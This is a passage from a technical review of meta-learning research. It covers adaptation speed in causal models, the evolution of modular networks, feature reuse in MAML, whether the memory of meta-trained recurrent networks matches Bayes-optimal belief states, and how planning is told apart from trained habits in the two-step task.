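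Their models store probabilities as logarithmic scores. With two values, as in the umbrella example, the change in a score is proportional to the change in log-odds. When the climate changes, the odds of rain rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of 6. By Bayes' rule, the odds of rain given an open umbrella also rise by a factor of 6, from 2.25 to 13.5, and so do the odds given a closed one. The reverse model therefore has to learn the same shift twice, as well as the new frequency of open umbrellas. With $K$ possible values, it has to learn the shift $K$ times, and Le Priol and colleagues prove that its $\delta$ is at least $K$ times that of the causal model.

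The outcome is less certain when someone interferes with the effect. Suppose the commuter's employer starts deciding at random each morning whether the umbrella should be open. The causal model must replace both its probabilities for the umbrella with the employer's rate. The reverse model must learn the new rate and also that the umbrella no longer predicts the rain. The table gives the sum of the squared changes in log-odds for each model.

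| Change | Causal model | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| Rain goes from 20% to 60% of days | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Employer has the umbrella open on 80% of days | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| Employer has the umbrella open on 99% of days | 51.9 | 41.5 |

An extreme rate such as 99% requires a large change to the causal model, because the probabilities for rainy days and dry days both have to move to 99%. In the reverse model, only one probability has to move that far. The other adjustment, making rain equally likely whether the umbrella is open or closed, is the same size at any rate the employer picks. In this example, the causal model starts closer only if the new rate is between about 39% and 93%. More generally, Le Priol and colleagues show that it starts closer if the effect's new distribution lies within a certain distance of a point determined by the old distributions. If cause and effect were independent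 to begin with, the causal model never starts closer, because only $P(B)$ has to change in the reverse model.

Le Priol and colleagues simulated variables with 20 values, using 100 random starting distributions. When they drew all distributions with equal probability, the causal model adapted faster to changes in the cause and the reverse model to changes in the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it still adapted faster on average over five changes of each kind. When the starting distributions put most of their weight on a few values, the causal model had a slight advantage for changes in the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage for changes in the effect. The large errors after changes in the effect then obscured any difference in the average.

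Another test counts directly against the parameter argument. The experimenters changed the effect's distribution for a single value of the cause. The causal model then had to update 20 scores, compared with 420 for the reverse model, but it showed no significant advantage.

Later studies also found advantages, but only under some conditions. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), causal models adapted slightly faster than other modular models and mostly updated the parts that described the changed mechanisms. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) applies the distance measure to models that include a sensitive attribute. The models for the two directions start equally close if only the distribution of that attribute changes, and the causal model starts closer in three other scenarios.

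How a model divides up its parameters matters here because gradient descent updates those parameters. An ideal Bayesian learner that knew only $P(A)$ could change would count the values of $A$ and ignore $B$. It would make the same predictions whether it factored the joint distribution in the causal or the reverse direction. The argument therefore applies most directly to learners like MAML, whose inner loop is gradient descent. A memory-based learner can acquire a different update rule in training, so changes confined to $P(A)$ give it a reason to keep counts of $A$ in memory, but not to divide its weights into causal parts.

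### Evolution under goals with shared parts

Biologists have studied a similar question about evolution. Organisms are largely modular, meaning their parts have many connections inside them and few between them, but simulated evolution usually produces non-modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is almost always some new connection between modules that improves performance.

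In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported that modular networks evolve if the goal keeps changing and each new goal combines the same subgoals differently. The networks developed a module for each subgoal and adapted to a new goal by rewiring the connections between modules. They suggested that the changing goals steer the population towards a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together. This is similar to MAML's search for good starting weights.

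Parter, Kashtan and Alon (*Facilitated Variation*, 2008) asked whether such populations also adapt faster to goals they had not encountered before. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs, $x$, $y$, $w$ and $z$. One goal was to output "true" if $x$ differs from $y$ or $w$ differs from $z$. The related goals replaced one "differs from" with "equals". Some populations had the same goal for all 100,000 generations, while others had a new one every 20 generations.

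Circuits from the changing environment often adapted to a familiar goal within one generation, usually by one or two mutations. Circuits from the constant environment needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. In one circuit from the changing environment, the genome stored information about past goals in two positions that worked as switches, each converting one module from "differs from" to "equals".

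To test the circuits on new goals, Parter and colleagues had equal numbers from both backgrounds compete. Descendants of the circuits from the changing environment took over in about 70% of runs when the new goal replaced one subgoal with an unfamiliar operation but kept the overall structure, and in about 75% when it combined familiar subgoals in a new way. The two backgrounds did equally well on randomly chosen goals, so the advantage was limited to goals with the same division into parts.

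Experiments with simulated RNA molecules, which were selected for folding into a given shape, gave weaker results. Molecules that evolved in the changing environment won about 68% of the contests on new combinations of familiar shapes, but adapted no faster when one of the shapes was unfamiliar.

When the goals varied at random instead, the populations typically found no solution from which they could adapt quickly. Some pairs of unrelated goals happened to have good solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between such goals evolved to switch quickly, but adapted poorly to new goals. The adaptable, modular circuits also usually had more gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues then kept the goal constant and slightly penalised large circuits, the adaptability disappeared within a few tens of generations.

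The effect also depends on the system. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), it appears only at certain rates of change, and not at all in some kinds of network. In a model of hosts and parasites, *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) found evolutionary innovation without any increase in modularity. There is some evidence for the effect in nature. Bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks, a link that *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) set out to test.

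### Modules from the cost of connections

Modules can also evolve when the task stays the same. In nervous systems, connections take material to build and energy to run. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether pressure to limit this use of material and energy would be enough to produce modular networks. Their simulated networks received an eight-pixel image and had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right side. In one condition selection favoured only correct answers, and in the other it also favoured networks with shorter connections. They ran 50 trials of each condition, with the same task throughout each trial's 25,000 generations.

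They measured modularity by a score $Q$, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same total number of connections. The median $Q$ was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56% of the trials with the cost and in none of the trials without it. The networks with the cost also performed better, perhaps because they had fewer connections to tune.

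Clune and colleagues then took networks with perfect scores and changed the question from whether there was an object on both sides to whether there was one on either side. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without one. When the question changed from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

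The first stage of this experiment did not reward adaptability. The networks became modular because modular networks have lower connection costs, and they adapted quickly because the new task had the same parts as the old one. Finding modules in a fast learner is therefore not good evidence that selection for fast learning produced them. The two causes can also work together, since networks with both a connection cost and changing goals were more modular than networks with either alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that a connection cost could create the first modules and that selection for adaptability could then develop them further, since it can't act until some modularity exists.

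The finding has held up in other settings. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review, reports that a higher connection cost also made designs for communication networks on computer chips more modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the cost also produces hierarchy, with modules inside larger modules, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even among equally modular networks. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) proposes another cause of modularity. A single genome may have to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of the body, and modules keep a new pattern from disrupting the old ones.

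### Fast learning from features that hardly change

MAML can be used to test what happens when designers select for fast adaptation without supplying causal parts or a connection cost. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked whether MAML's inner loop reshapes a network for each new task or mostly reuses features already in place. They used a standard set of photographs, with each task requiring the network to tell five new classes apart after seeing one or five labelled examples of each.

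The network had four layers that process the image and a final layer that assigns it to a class. After ordinary MAML training, Raghu and colleagues froze the first four layers while the network adapted to new tasks. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also measured how similar each layer's activity was before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The image-processing layers scored above 0.9 and the final layer below 0.5. The same pattern was present early in training.

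They then built a simpler method, ANIL, in which the inner loop changes only the final layer during both training and testing. ANIL roughly matched MAML on image tasks and matched or beat it on three reinforcement-learning tasks. When a simulated robot had to learn which way to run, ANIL's average return was 363, compared with 170 for MAML. After training, they could also discard the final layer and classify a new image by comparing its features with those of the labelled examples.

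This is fast adaptation with very little relearning, as the counting argument would predict, but the features only have to separate the classes and need not correspond to causes of anything. The task design also explains part of the result. An output of the network may stand for dogs in one task and airplanes in the next, so the final layer has to change every time, whereas edges and textures remain useful throughout.

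How far the result extends depends on how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a method that does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the image-processing layers and leaving the final one fixed. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset. Reusing features may therefore work poorly when the new tasks require different ones.

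### Sparse changes and world models

Fast adaptation favours structure mainly when the changes between tasks are sparse, meaning that each change affects only a few of the mechanisms. Even then, Le Priol's results show that the size of the change also matters.

Sparsity also depends on how the learner represents the world. Bengio and colleagues tested this by letting the learner observe only $X$ and $Y$, each a mixture of $A$ and $B$. A change in $P(A)$ then affected both $X$ and $Y$, so neither variable captured it alone. They gave the learner a one-parameter transformation of its observations and trained that parameter together with the belief about causal direction. The learner learned to undo the mixing and recovered the original variables, apart from their order and sign. Adaptation speed can therefore help a learner find the variables in which changes are sparse, at least in this very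 simple case. The problem is much harder for an agent that sees a maze as an image, because moving one wall can alter many pixels.

In Duan's mazes, the layout and the target's position are new in each trial, but the rules of movement stay the same. Sparsity favours keeping what the learner knows about movement separate from what it knows about the layout. It doesn't favour any particular way of representing the layout, because almost all of the layout changes at once. If only one door changed between trials, a representation with a separate entry for each door would have a clear advantage.

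A system can have this kind of structure without having a world model. Parter's circuits had a module for each subgoal, and their genomes stored information about past goals, but the circuits didn't predict how an environment would respond. MAML's image features also support fast learning without such predictions. Conversely, a single table of how often each combination of rain and open umbrella occurs predicts ordinary days well, but doesn't show whether it will rain if someone opens the umbrella regardless of the weather.

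In Bengio's experiments, a learner that settles on the right causal direction has stored information about how its environment responds to interventions, which is the third of the five senses of having a model. This knowledge holds across episodes, and the learner doesn't use it to plan. However, both candidate models could already predict rain and umbrellas before the outer loop began, so selection for fast adaptation only picked the better of two existing world models.

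## What the memory of meta-trained networks contains

In some small tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal player should believe after each observation. They can then train a network on the same tasks and check whether its memory tracks those beliefs, as Ortega and colleagues predicted. Mikulik and colleagues tested this prediction with state-machine simulation, a method they adapted from theoretical computer science. The experimenter looks for a way to translate the internal states of one system into those of the other so that the states continue to match after each observation and the two systems give the same outputs.

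### Translating one memory into another

An ideal predictor for a coin of unknown bias needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. Suppose three other predictors keep different records of the same tosses.

| Record | Do the counts follow from the record? | Does the record follow from the counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of tosses | yes | no |
| Number of heads | no | yes |
| Number of heads and total number of tosses | yes | yes |

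Two heads and one tail can come from three different lists of tosses, so the counts don't determine the list. After 20 tosses, there are 21 possible pairs of counts but more than a million possible lists. Translating a network's memory into the counts tests whether the memory holds everything the network needs, and translating the counts into the memory tests whether it also holds anything else, such as the order of the tosses.

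The translation also has to keep working as new observations arrive. Each system has an update rule $g$, which computes the next memory state from the observation $x$ and the present state $s$, and an output rule $f$. System $M$ simulates system $N$ if there is a map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ such that

$$\phi(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, \phi(s)), \qquad f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, \phi(s))$$

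The first equation means that updating and then translating gives the same state as translating and then updating. The second means that the outputs agree. Two systems are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

A trained network meets these conditions only approximately, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how far it missed them:

1. They gave the network and the ideal agent the same observations and, in tasks with actions, the same actions and rewards.
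2. They reduced the network's memory to the few directions in which it varied most, using as many directions as the ideal agent's memory had numbers.
3. They trained a small neural network to translate states in one direction and another to translate them back.
4. On 500 new sequences, they measured the mean squared difference between the translated states and the real ones, which is the state error.
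5. They put each translated state into the other system and compared the resulting output with the original, which gave the output error.

A more powerful translator can't remove every error. If several network states correspond to the same pair of counts, the translator can output only one state for that pair, and the average gives the lowest mean squared error. For example, if the three orders of two heads and one tail leave a unit in the network at 1, 2 and 3, the best translation is 2, with a mean squared error of 2/3. The network might also respond badly to an averaged state that it never reaches in normal use.

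### What an untrained network already holds

Many studies test only whether beliefs can be decoded from a network's activity. This is weak evidence because even an untrained recurrent network can hold a great deal of information about its inputs. Each input changes the activity of a randomly connected network, and different histories tend to leave it in different states. The network's state is therefore a detailed record of past inputs, from which a flexible decoder can compute the belief itself. This is called the reservoir effect. In the bandit tasks of Mikulik and colleagues, even the states of untrained networks could be mapped to an ideal agent's states with little error.

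*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the decodable information comes from training. The study simulated two experiments in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The networks learned to predict future reward. The ideal belief gave the probability of each of 25 hidden states, which included how much time had passed. After training, a linear readout of the networks' activity explained 61% of the variance in these beliefs in one experiment and 67% in the other. Before training, it already explained 38% and 41%.

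Trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their activity changed over time. An ideal belief takes longer to return to its resting state after an odour than after a reward. Every trained network showed this difference, but the untrained ones did not. Hennig and colleagues found that two units were enough to predict reward accurately, although networks that small encoded the beliefs much less completely. Each network learned a single task, so the experiment didn't involve meta-learning, but it shows why an untrained control is necessary and why good performance alone doesn't imply a full belief state.

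In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), a related study of value learning, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst tracked the mutual information between a network's hidden state and the ideal beliefs. During training, this mutual information rose for beliefs about facts that affected the best action and fell for beliefs about irrelevant facts. Learning from reward can therefore remove some useless information as well as add information the task requires.

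### The right behaviour with a redundant memory

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps in each episode. They trained ten networks on each task, each from different random starting weights. In the prediction tasks, the networks forecast coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential or Gaussian distributions. In the bandits, they repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown average payoffs. Each task had a known prior over its hidden quantities, so the researchers could calculate the Bayes-optimal strategy.

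The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents, in both their predictions and the reward they earned. The runs differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour. The networks still matched the ideal agents reasonably well when the experimenters extended the episodes from the 20 steps used in training to 30. Networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a short window of recent observations, did much worse.

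In the structural comparison, when the experimenters translated the networks' states into the ideal agents' states, the state and output errors were both low, so the ideal agents simulated the networks well. When they translated the other way, the output error was often substantial. The networks' memories held the information in the belief state and updated it correctly, but also seemed to hold other information about the past.

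Mikulik and colleagues illustrate their explanation with the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Both contain two heads and one tail, so they put the ideal predictor in the same state. A trained network might end up in a different state after each, because it has not fully learned that the order is irrelevant.

The networks also had plenty of room for extra information. Their memories held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks, while the ideal agents needed two to four. In preliminary tests, layers three units wide could in principle learn the prediction tasks well, but the smallest networks trained more slowly and less reliably.

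Part of the output error in the reverse direction may come from the method. To put a translated state into a network, the experimenters filled in the few directions they had kept and set all the others to their averages. The directions they kept accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories, so this step could have removed something that affected the output.

The experiment confirms two of the five senses of having a model, the as-if model and the stored information. It also supports matching updates, since the translated memory moved in step with the belief state after each observation. But a memory that held a full list of tosses would pass that test too, because adding a toss to the list always changes the counts correctly. Only the reverse translation could have shown that the memory was a belief state and nothing more. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent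 Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) likewise concluded from several illustrative experiments that the activity of such agents works as a belief state, though that activity could also contain other information.

### How training can merge histories

Wentworth's theorem applies only when using more memory is penalized, and ordinary training has no explicit penalty for it. Gradient descent can still simplify a network's memory. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units on every sequence of zeros and ones up to ten digits long. The network had to report whether the number of ones was odd or even, which requires only two memory states.

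At first, the network's memory developed a separate state for each sequence. Around the time the training error reached zero, many of these states merged. The network then gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 digits, the longest the experimenters tried.

Their explanation depends on the network's output varying continuously with its memory state. Suppose two histories require the same outputs from now on, and the network already produces them after the first history but not after the second. Moving the second history's memory state towards the first's moves its output towards the right one, so merging the states can be the fastest way to reduce the error. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and in every pair the two histories required the same outputs whatever came next.

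The merging was incomplete. Van Rossem and Saxe calculate that merging requires enough training data, small initial weights and sufficiently long sequences, but some pairs that met these conditions stayed separate. The final memory still had far more than two states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports that continuing to train a network after it has mastered a task seems to bring equivalent states closer together, so more training might reduce the redundancy further.

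These tasks had fixed right answers, but in a coin-prediction task the next toss may differ after two equivalent histories, so the pressure to merge their states appears only on average over many samples. The mechanism suggests that a meta-trained network may simplify its memory somewhat without any explicit incentive, but it doesn't predict a minimal belief state.

### Adding a prediction objective

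The bandit agents that Mikulik and colleagues studied learned from reward alone, as did those in Duan's RL² and in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which introduced the same approach at about the same time. Such a network has to learn from reward both what to remember and how to act on it. VariBAD, described in the first section, splits this learning between an encoder trained only to predict the whole trial and a policy trained only on reward.

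Zintgraf and colleagues also penalised the encoder for changing its belief, so that it did so only when the change improved predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. On their grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD needed until the third episode to match an agent that was given the goal's location, and it kept matching it afterwards. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level in the second episode.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used a similar design to test what prediction does to memory. Their encoder is a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow layer, the bottleneck, which has between 4 and 16 units depending on the task. The bottleneck represents a probability distribution $q_t$ over a hidden variable $m_t$. At each step, the encoder learns to increase

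$$\log p(o_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) + \log p(r_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

The first two terms favour accurate predictions of the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the next reward $r_{t+1}$, given the action $a_t$. The last term penalises changes in the belief, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.01. Unlike VariBAD, the method predicts only one step ahead and allows the hidden facts to change during an episode. A separate policy network receives the bottleneck's activity and learns from reward. For comparison, Kuo and colleagues trained RL² agents with the same recurrent layer and bottleneck but no prediction.

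They chose six classes of task for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs:

- The two-armed bandit had levers whose chances of paying out stayed fixed for 40 steps.
- In the changing bandit, each lever switched at random between a higher and a lower chance of paying out. There were three versions, which differed in how alike the two levers were.
- In the Tiger task, one of two doors hid a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the treasure door earned 10 points and opening the tiger's door cost 100. The agent could also pay 1 point to listen, which pointed to the tiger's location correctly 80% or 70% of the time.
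- In the moving Tiger task, the tiger also changed doors with probability 0.1 at each step.
- The oracle bandit had ten ordinary levers and an eleventh that revealed which of them was best.
- In the cart task, the agent steered along a track towards a goal at one end or the other, and had to work out which end from noisy rewards.

Their simulation test was stricter than the earlier one in that the ideal agent generated the comparison sequences, so the networks had to match its beliefs in the situations that optimal play produces. The table shows the state error for translating the ideal agent's beliefs into the bottleneck, which tests whether the bottleneck holds superfluous information. Lower values are better.

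| Task | RL² | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Changing bandit, similar levers | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Moving Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 |
| Cart | 0.305 | 0.132 |

The predictive agents had the lower error in every row, even in tasks where both kinds of agent earned nearly optimal rewards. Both had a bottleneck of the same size, so a narrow layer alone does not explain the difference. When translating in the other direction, from the bottleneck into the belief, the predictive agents did not consistently have the lower error. In the Tiger task with 80% accuracy, for example, the average error was 0.0008 for RL² and 0.0031 for the predictive agents, whose results varied widely between runs. The RL² agents had the necessary information in that task but had not reduced it to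 the belief state.

The improvement was in the bottleneck, but the recurrent layer carries the memory from one step to the next, and there neither kind of agent came close to a minimal belief state. In the two-armed bandit, the error for translating the belief into the recurrent layer was larger for the predictive agents (0.21) than for RL² (0.11). This confirms, with a different type of recurrent network and longer episodes, the redundancy that Mikulik and colleagues found. At every step, the predictive agents computed something close to a belief state from a memory that held more information than a belief state needs.

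### When the belief state affects performance

In the oracle bandit, one of the ten ordinary levers gives 5 points and the rest give 1. The eleventh lever, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a reward of 0.3 means the third lever is best. In a six-step episode, pulling the oracle once and then the winning lever five times earns an average of 25.55 points before discounting. An agent that ignored the oracle and tried the ordinary levers one by one until it found the winning one would average 14.4.

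Only the predictive agents learned the optimal strategy. The RL² agents learned to pull the oracle first but didn't use its information consistently. The path lengths in the first section couldn't show whether Duan's agent had forgotten the target or had failed to act on what it remembered, but here the internal measurements give some evidence. The error in computing the ideal belief averaged 0.005 from the RL² agents' recurrent layer and 0.065 from their bottleneck. Much of the information seems to have been in memory but lost before the agents chose an action, although the runs varied too much to be certain.

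Prediction may help here because it gives the encoder useful feedback before the policy is good. To predict the third lever's reward, the encoder has to use the oracle's number, even if the agent pulled that lever for no good reason. When reward is the only training signal, remembering the number doesn't help until the agent also learns to act on it.

The hardest version of the Tiger task also separated the two methods. Opening a door has a positive expected payoff only if

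$$10p - 100(1-p) > 0$$

where $p$ is the probability that the treasure is behind it. The agent must therefore be more than 91% sure. With 70% accuracy and a tiger that stays put, three consecutive signals pointing to the same door are enough. If the tiger may move between signals, the agent needs five, and no number of signals can raise its confidence above about 92%. Only the predictive agents came close to the optimal return in this version.

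Kuo and colleagues then tested the agents from this version on a moving Tiger task with 80% accuracy, without further training. The predictive agents averaged a return of −15.94 and the RL² agents −25.56. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to a better representation of the belief updates that the two tasks share. But the RL² agents had also done worse on the original task, so they may just have started with a worse policy.

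The returns leave some doubt about what transferred. If they include the 5% discount per step that Kuo and colleagues applied to rewards, an agent that only listened would score −15.7 in a 30-step episode or −17.4 in a 40-step one. The RL² agents would then have done better never to open a door. The predictive agents avoided those losses, but their average return alone doesn't show that they gained much by opening doors at the right time.

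A second transfer test used the oracle bandit. The agents trained first on tasks in which the winning lever was always one of the first five, and then on tasks in which it was one of the other five. The predictive agents learned the new tasks faster. This is more evidence that they had learned something in training about how the tasks worked, since the winning levers had changed.

### Which part of the design matters

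Kuo and colleagues removed parts of their method to find out which ones made the encoder match the ideal beliefs. Training the encoder on reward as well as prediction didn't consistently improve the match. Learning to predict was therefore enough to form the belief, and the reward was needed only to train the policy.

The penalty on changes in belief had mixed effects. Without it, the oracle agents' bottleneck no longer held enough information to compute the ideal belief, and the error for doing so rose from 0.001 to 0.24. In the changing bandit with similar levers, the error for translating the belief into the bottleneck fell from 0.011 to 0.005 without the penalty. In the cart task, that error fell from 0.13 to 0.03, but the error for computing the belief from the bottleneck rose from 0.002 to 0.018.

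In the oracle bandit, a bottleneck of one or two dimensions gave poor returns and a poor match with the ideal beliefs. With more dimensions, up to the maximum of 32, the match stayed good, so the method didn't depend on choosing exactly the right size.

Kuo and colleagues didn't test an agent with the information penalty but without prediction, so their results can't separate the effect of penalizing information from that of requiring predictions. An agent with only the penalty would also be closer to the conditions of Wentworth's theorem.

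The RL² agents are the more direct test of whether selection for fast learning produces a world model. Training them for reward usually produced good behaviour and a memory from which the belief state could be computed, but not a memory limited to that belief. The predictive agents came closer because their designers had also trained them to model the environment's responses. As in VariBAD, though, their policy acted directly on the belief and didn't plan with the predictions.

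All this evidence comes from tasks whose ideal solutions researchers can calculate. The ideal belief is a single probability in the Tiger task and ten probabilities in the oracle bandit. In one of Duan's mazes, it would have to cover every layout and target position that fits what the agent has seen. Mikulik and colleagues point out that their method could compare two trained agents without an ideal agent, but the experimenter would still need test sequences that cover enough of what the agents might encounter. In complex tasks, training may also produce a strategy far from Bayes-optimal, and their experiments don't show what the memory would contain in that case.

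## Whether meta-trained agents plan with a model

The agents in the previous section formed a belief from their experience and acted on it directly. Planning, the fifth sense of having a model, would also require them to compare the predicted results of different actions.

Far-sighted behaviour doesn't prove that an agent plans. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, a network trained on a five-step version of the oracle bandit started each episode by pulling the oracle, then pulled the winning lever until the end. The oracle gave 0.55 points on average and an untested ordinary lever 1.4, so the network sacrificed immediate reward for information. A planner would do the same, but so would a network that had learned over many episodes that starting with the oracle leads to higher totals. Kuo's RL² agents never used the oracle this reliably. The earlier network received each possible reward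 as a separate input, which may have made the oracle's clue easier to use.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to tell planning from habit. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version, in which a person first chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to one of two second stages 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The person then makes another choice, which may earn money, and the chances of winning drift slowly throughout the task.

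*Learning to reinforcement learn* used a simpler version, described here with buttons and rooms. The left button leads to the red room with probability 0.75 and to the blue room otherwise, and the right button reverses these probabilities. One room gives 1 point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better room is chosen at random for each episode of ten trials, but the buttons work the same way in every episode.

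Suppose an agent presses the right button on its first trial, lands in the red room by a rare transition, and earns a point. A habit learner strengthens whatever action came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to press right again. A planner reasons that the red room is now 90% likely to be the good one. Its next visit there should earn 0.82 points on average, and a visit to the blue room 0.18. The expected reward for each button is then

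$$\text{left: } 0.75 \times 0.82 + 0.25 \times 0.18 = 0.66$$

$$\text{right: } 0.25 \times 0.82 + 0.75 \times 0.18 = 0.34$$

The planner therefore switches to the left button, even though pressing the right one has just led to a reward. The two kinds of learner also differ after a rare transition without a reward.

| Last trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats | repeats |
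| Rare transition, reward | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats |

### Networks with the planner's pattern

*Learning to reinforcement learn* trained a recurrent network of 48 units on this task with a model-free algorithm, which adjusts actions according to reward without learning a model of where they lead. The experimenters then froze the weights and found the planner's pattern in how often the network repeated its choice after each kind of trial. When they withheld reward information from the network's input, its performance fell to chance.

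Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) built a theory of the brain on this result. They proposed that the chemical messenger dopamine acts as the outer loop by slowly adjusting the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and that the activity of the prefrontal network carries out the fast learning. The apparent planning of humans and rats in the two-step task could therefore come from training that involves no planning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites an experiment by Hattori and colleagues that fits this theory. Animals had to learn which option was rewarded and relearn after reversals. Their improvement across sessions depended on changes in the connections of one prefrontal area, while their learning within a session depended on that area's recurrent activity.

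Wang and colleagues again found the planner's pattern in networks with frozen weights. They also examined the networks' reward prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse an outcome is than expected. A rare transition to the good room, for example, produces a positive error only in a system that already expects more reward from that room. In one trained network, the errors of a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variance in the network's errors, and those of a model-free algorithm for almost none. The network's expectations thus reflected how the task worked, but a network can have an expectation about the red room without simulating a button press.

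### The same choices without looking ahead

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown how to get the planner's pattern without planning. Their simplest example is an agent that treats the end of one trial as a cue for the next. It learns four rules:

- After a reward in the red room, press left.
- After a reward in the blue room, press right.
- After no reward in the red room, press right.
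- After no reward in the blue room, press left.

An agent that follows these rules switches buttons after a rare, rewarded trial, as the planner does. If it presses right, lands in the red room and earns a point, it follows the first rule and presses left next. The agent never predicts where a button will lead, and it can learn all four rules by ordinary model-free learning.

A more capable agent uses Bayes' rule to track which room is currently more rewarding. It then presses the button that has usually led to a reward when that room was the better one. Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state agent because it infers a hidden, or latent, state. In the earlier example, it also becomes 90% sure that the red room is the better one and presses left, but it uses a fixed rule to choose a button based on that belief and doesn't calculate the expected rewards.

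They compared the agents' scores on a version of the task where common transitions had probability 0.8 and the rooms' reward probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, swapped every 50 trials. With the best settings for each agent, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and a simple habit learner on 59.4%. The latent-state agent did about as well as the planner. On the original version for human participants, the planner and the habit learner scored almost the same, 55.7% and 55.8%. Training on reward alone therefore doesn't favor planning over a well-chosen set of reactions.

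Akam and colleagues thought such strategies unlikely in most human studies, because participants were told how the task worked and did only about 200 trials. The useful regularity appears only after the good room has changed several times. They considered heavily trained animals more likely to find it. Meta-training creates the same opportunity, since the outer loop can pick up any regularity that holds across episodes. In Wang's version the buttons always worked the same way, so "when the red room is the good one, press left" was correct in every episode. Wang and colleagues raise this objection in *Learning to reinforcement learn* and suspect that their network does work this way.

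### What could separate planning from trained reactions

The usual analysis looks only at whether the agent repeats its last choice, and it can make a plain habit learner look like a planner. Suppose the red room is the good one and a habit learner has learned that left is the better button. It will probably press left again whatever the outcome. In Wang's task, 90% of its left presses will end in either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, the two cases in which a planner repeats its choice. Only 10% of presses of the wrong button end that way. So when the experimenter sorts the trials by outcome, the learner seems to take the transition into account. Akam and colleagues removed this false effect by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct.

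Examining the influence of earlier trials rules out the agent with four rules, because only the most recent trial influences its choices. Miller and colleagues had analysed rats' choices this way, going back five trials. Wang and colleagues ran a corresponding analysis on their networks and argue that the pattern in the rats excludes an alternative, model-free mechanism. But in Akam's simulations, the influence of earlier trials faded gradually for both the latent-state agent and the planner, so this analysis can't easily separate them.

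Fitting both models to every choice can distinguish the two agents better, because they learn about the rooms differently. The standard planner in these studies keeps a separate running average for each room. After a reward in the red room, it raises its estimate for red and leaves blue unchanged. The latent-state agent also lowers its estimate for blue, since only one room can be the good one. With 10,000 trials in each simulated session, Akam and colleagues could tell which agent had produced the data. They warned that this would be harder in real experiments, with far fewer trials and possibly a mixture of strategies.

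*What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Ji-An and Mattar, 2022) applied this approach to trained networks. Model-based and latent-state models fitted the networks' behaviour best, but only the latent-state models gave choice probabilities that agreed with the networks' own from trial to trial. The networks also moved closer to a latent-state representation during training. This brief conference report is the most direct evidence on what Wang's networks had learned, and it supports the suspicion in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

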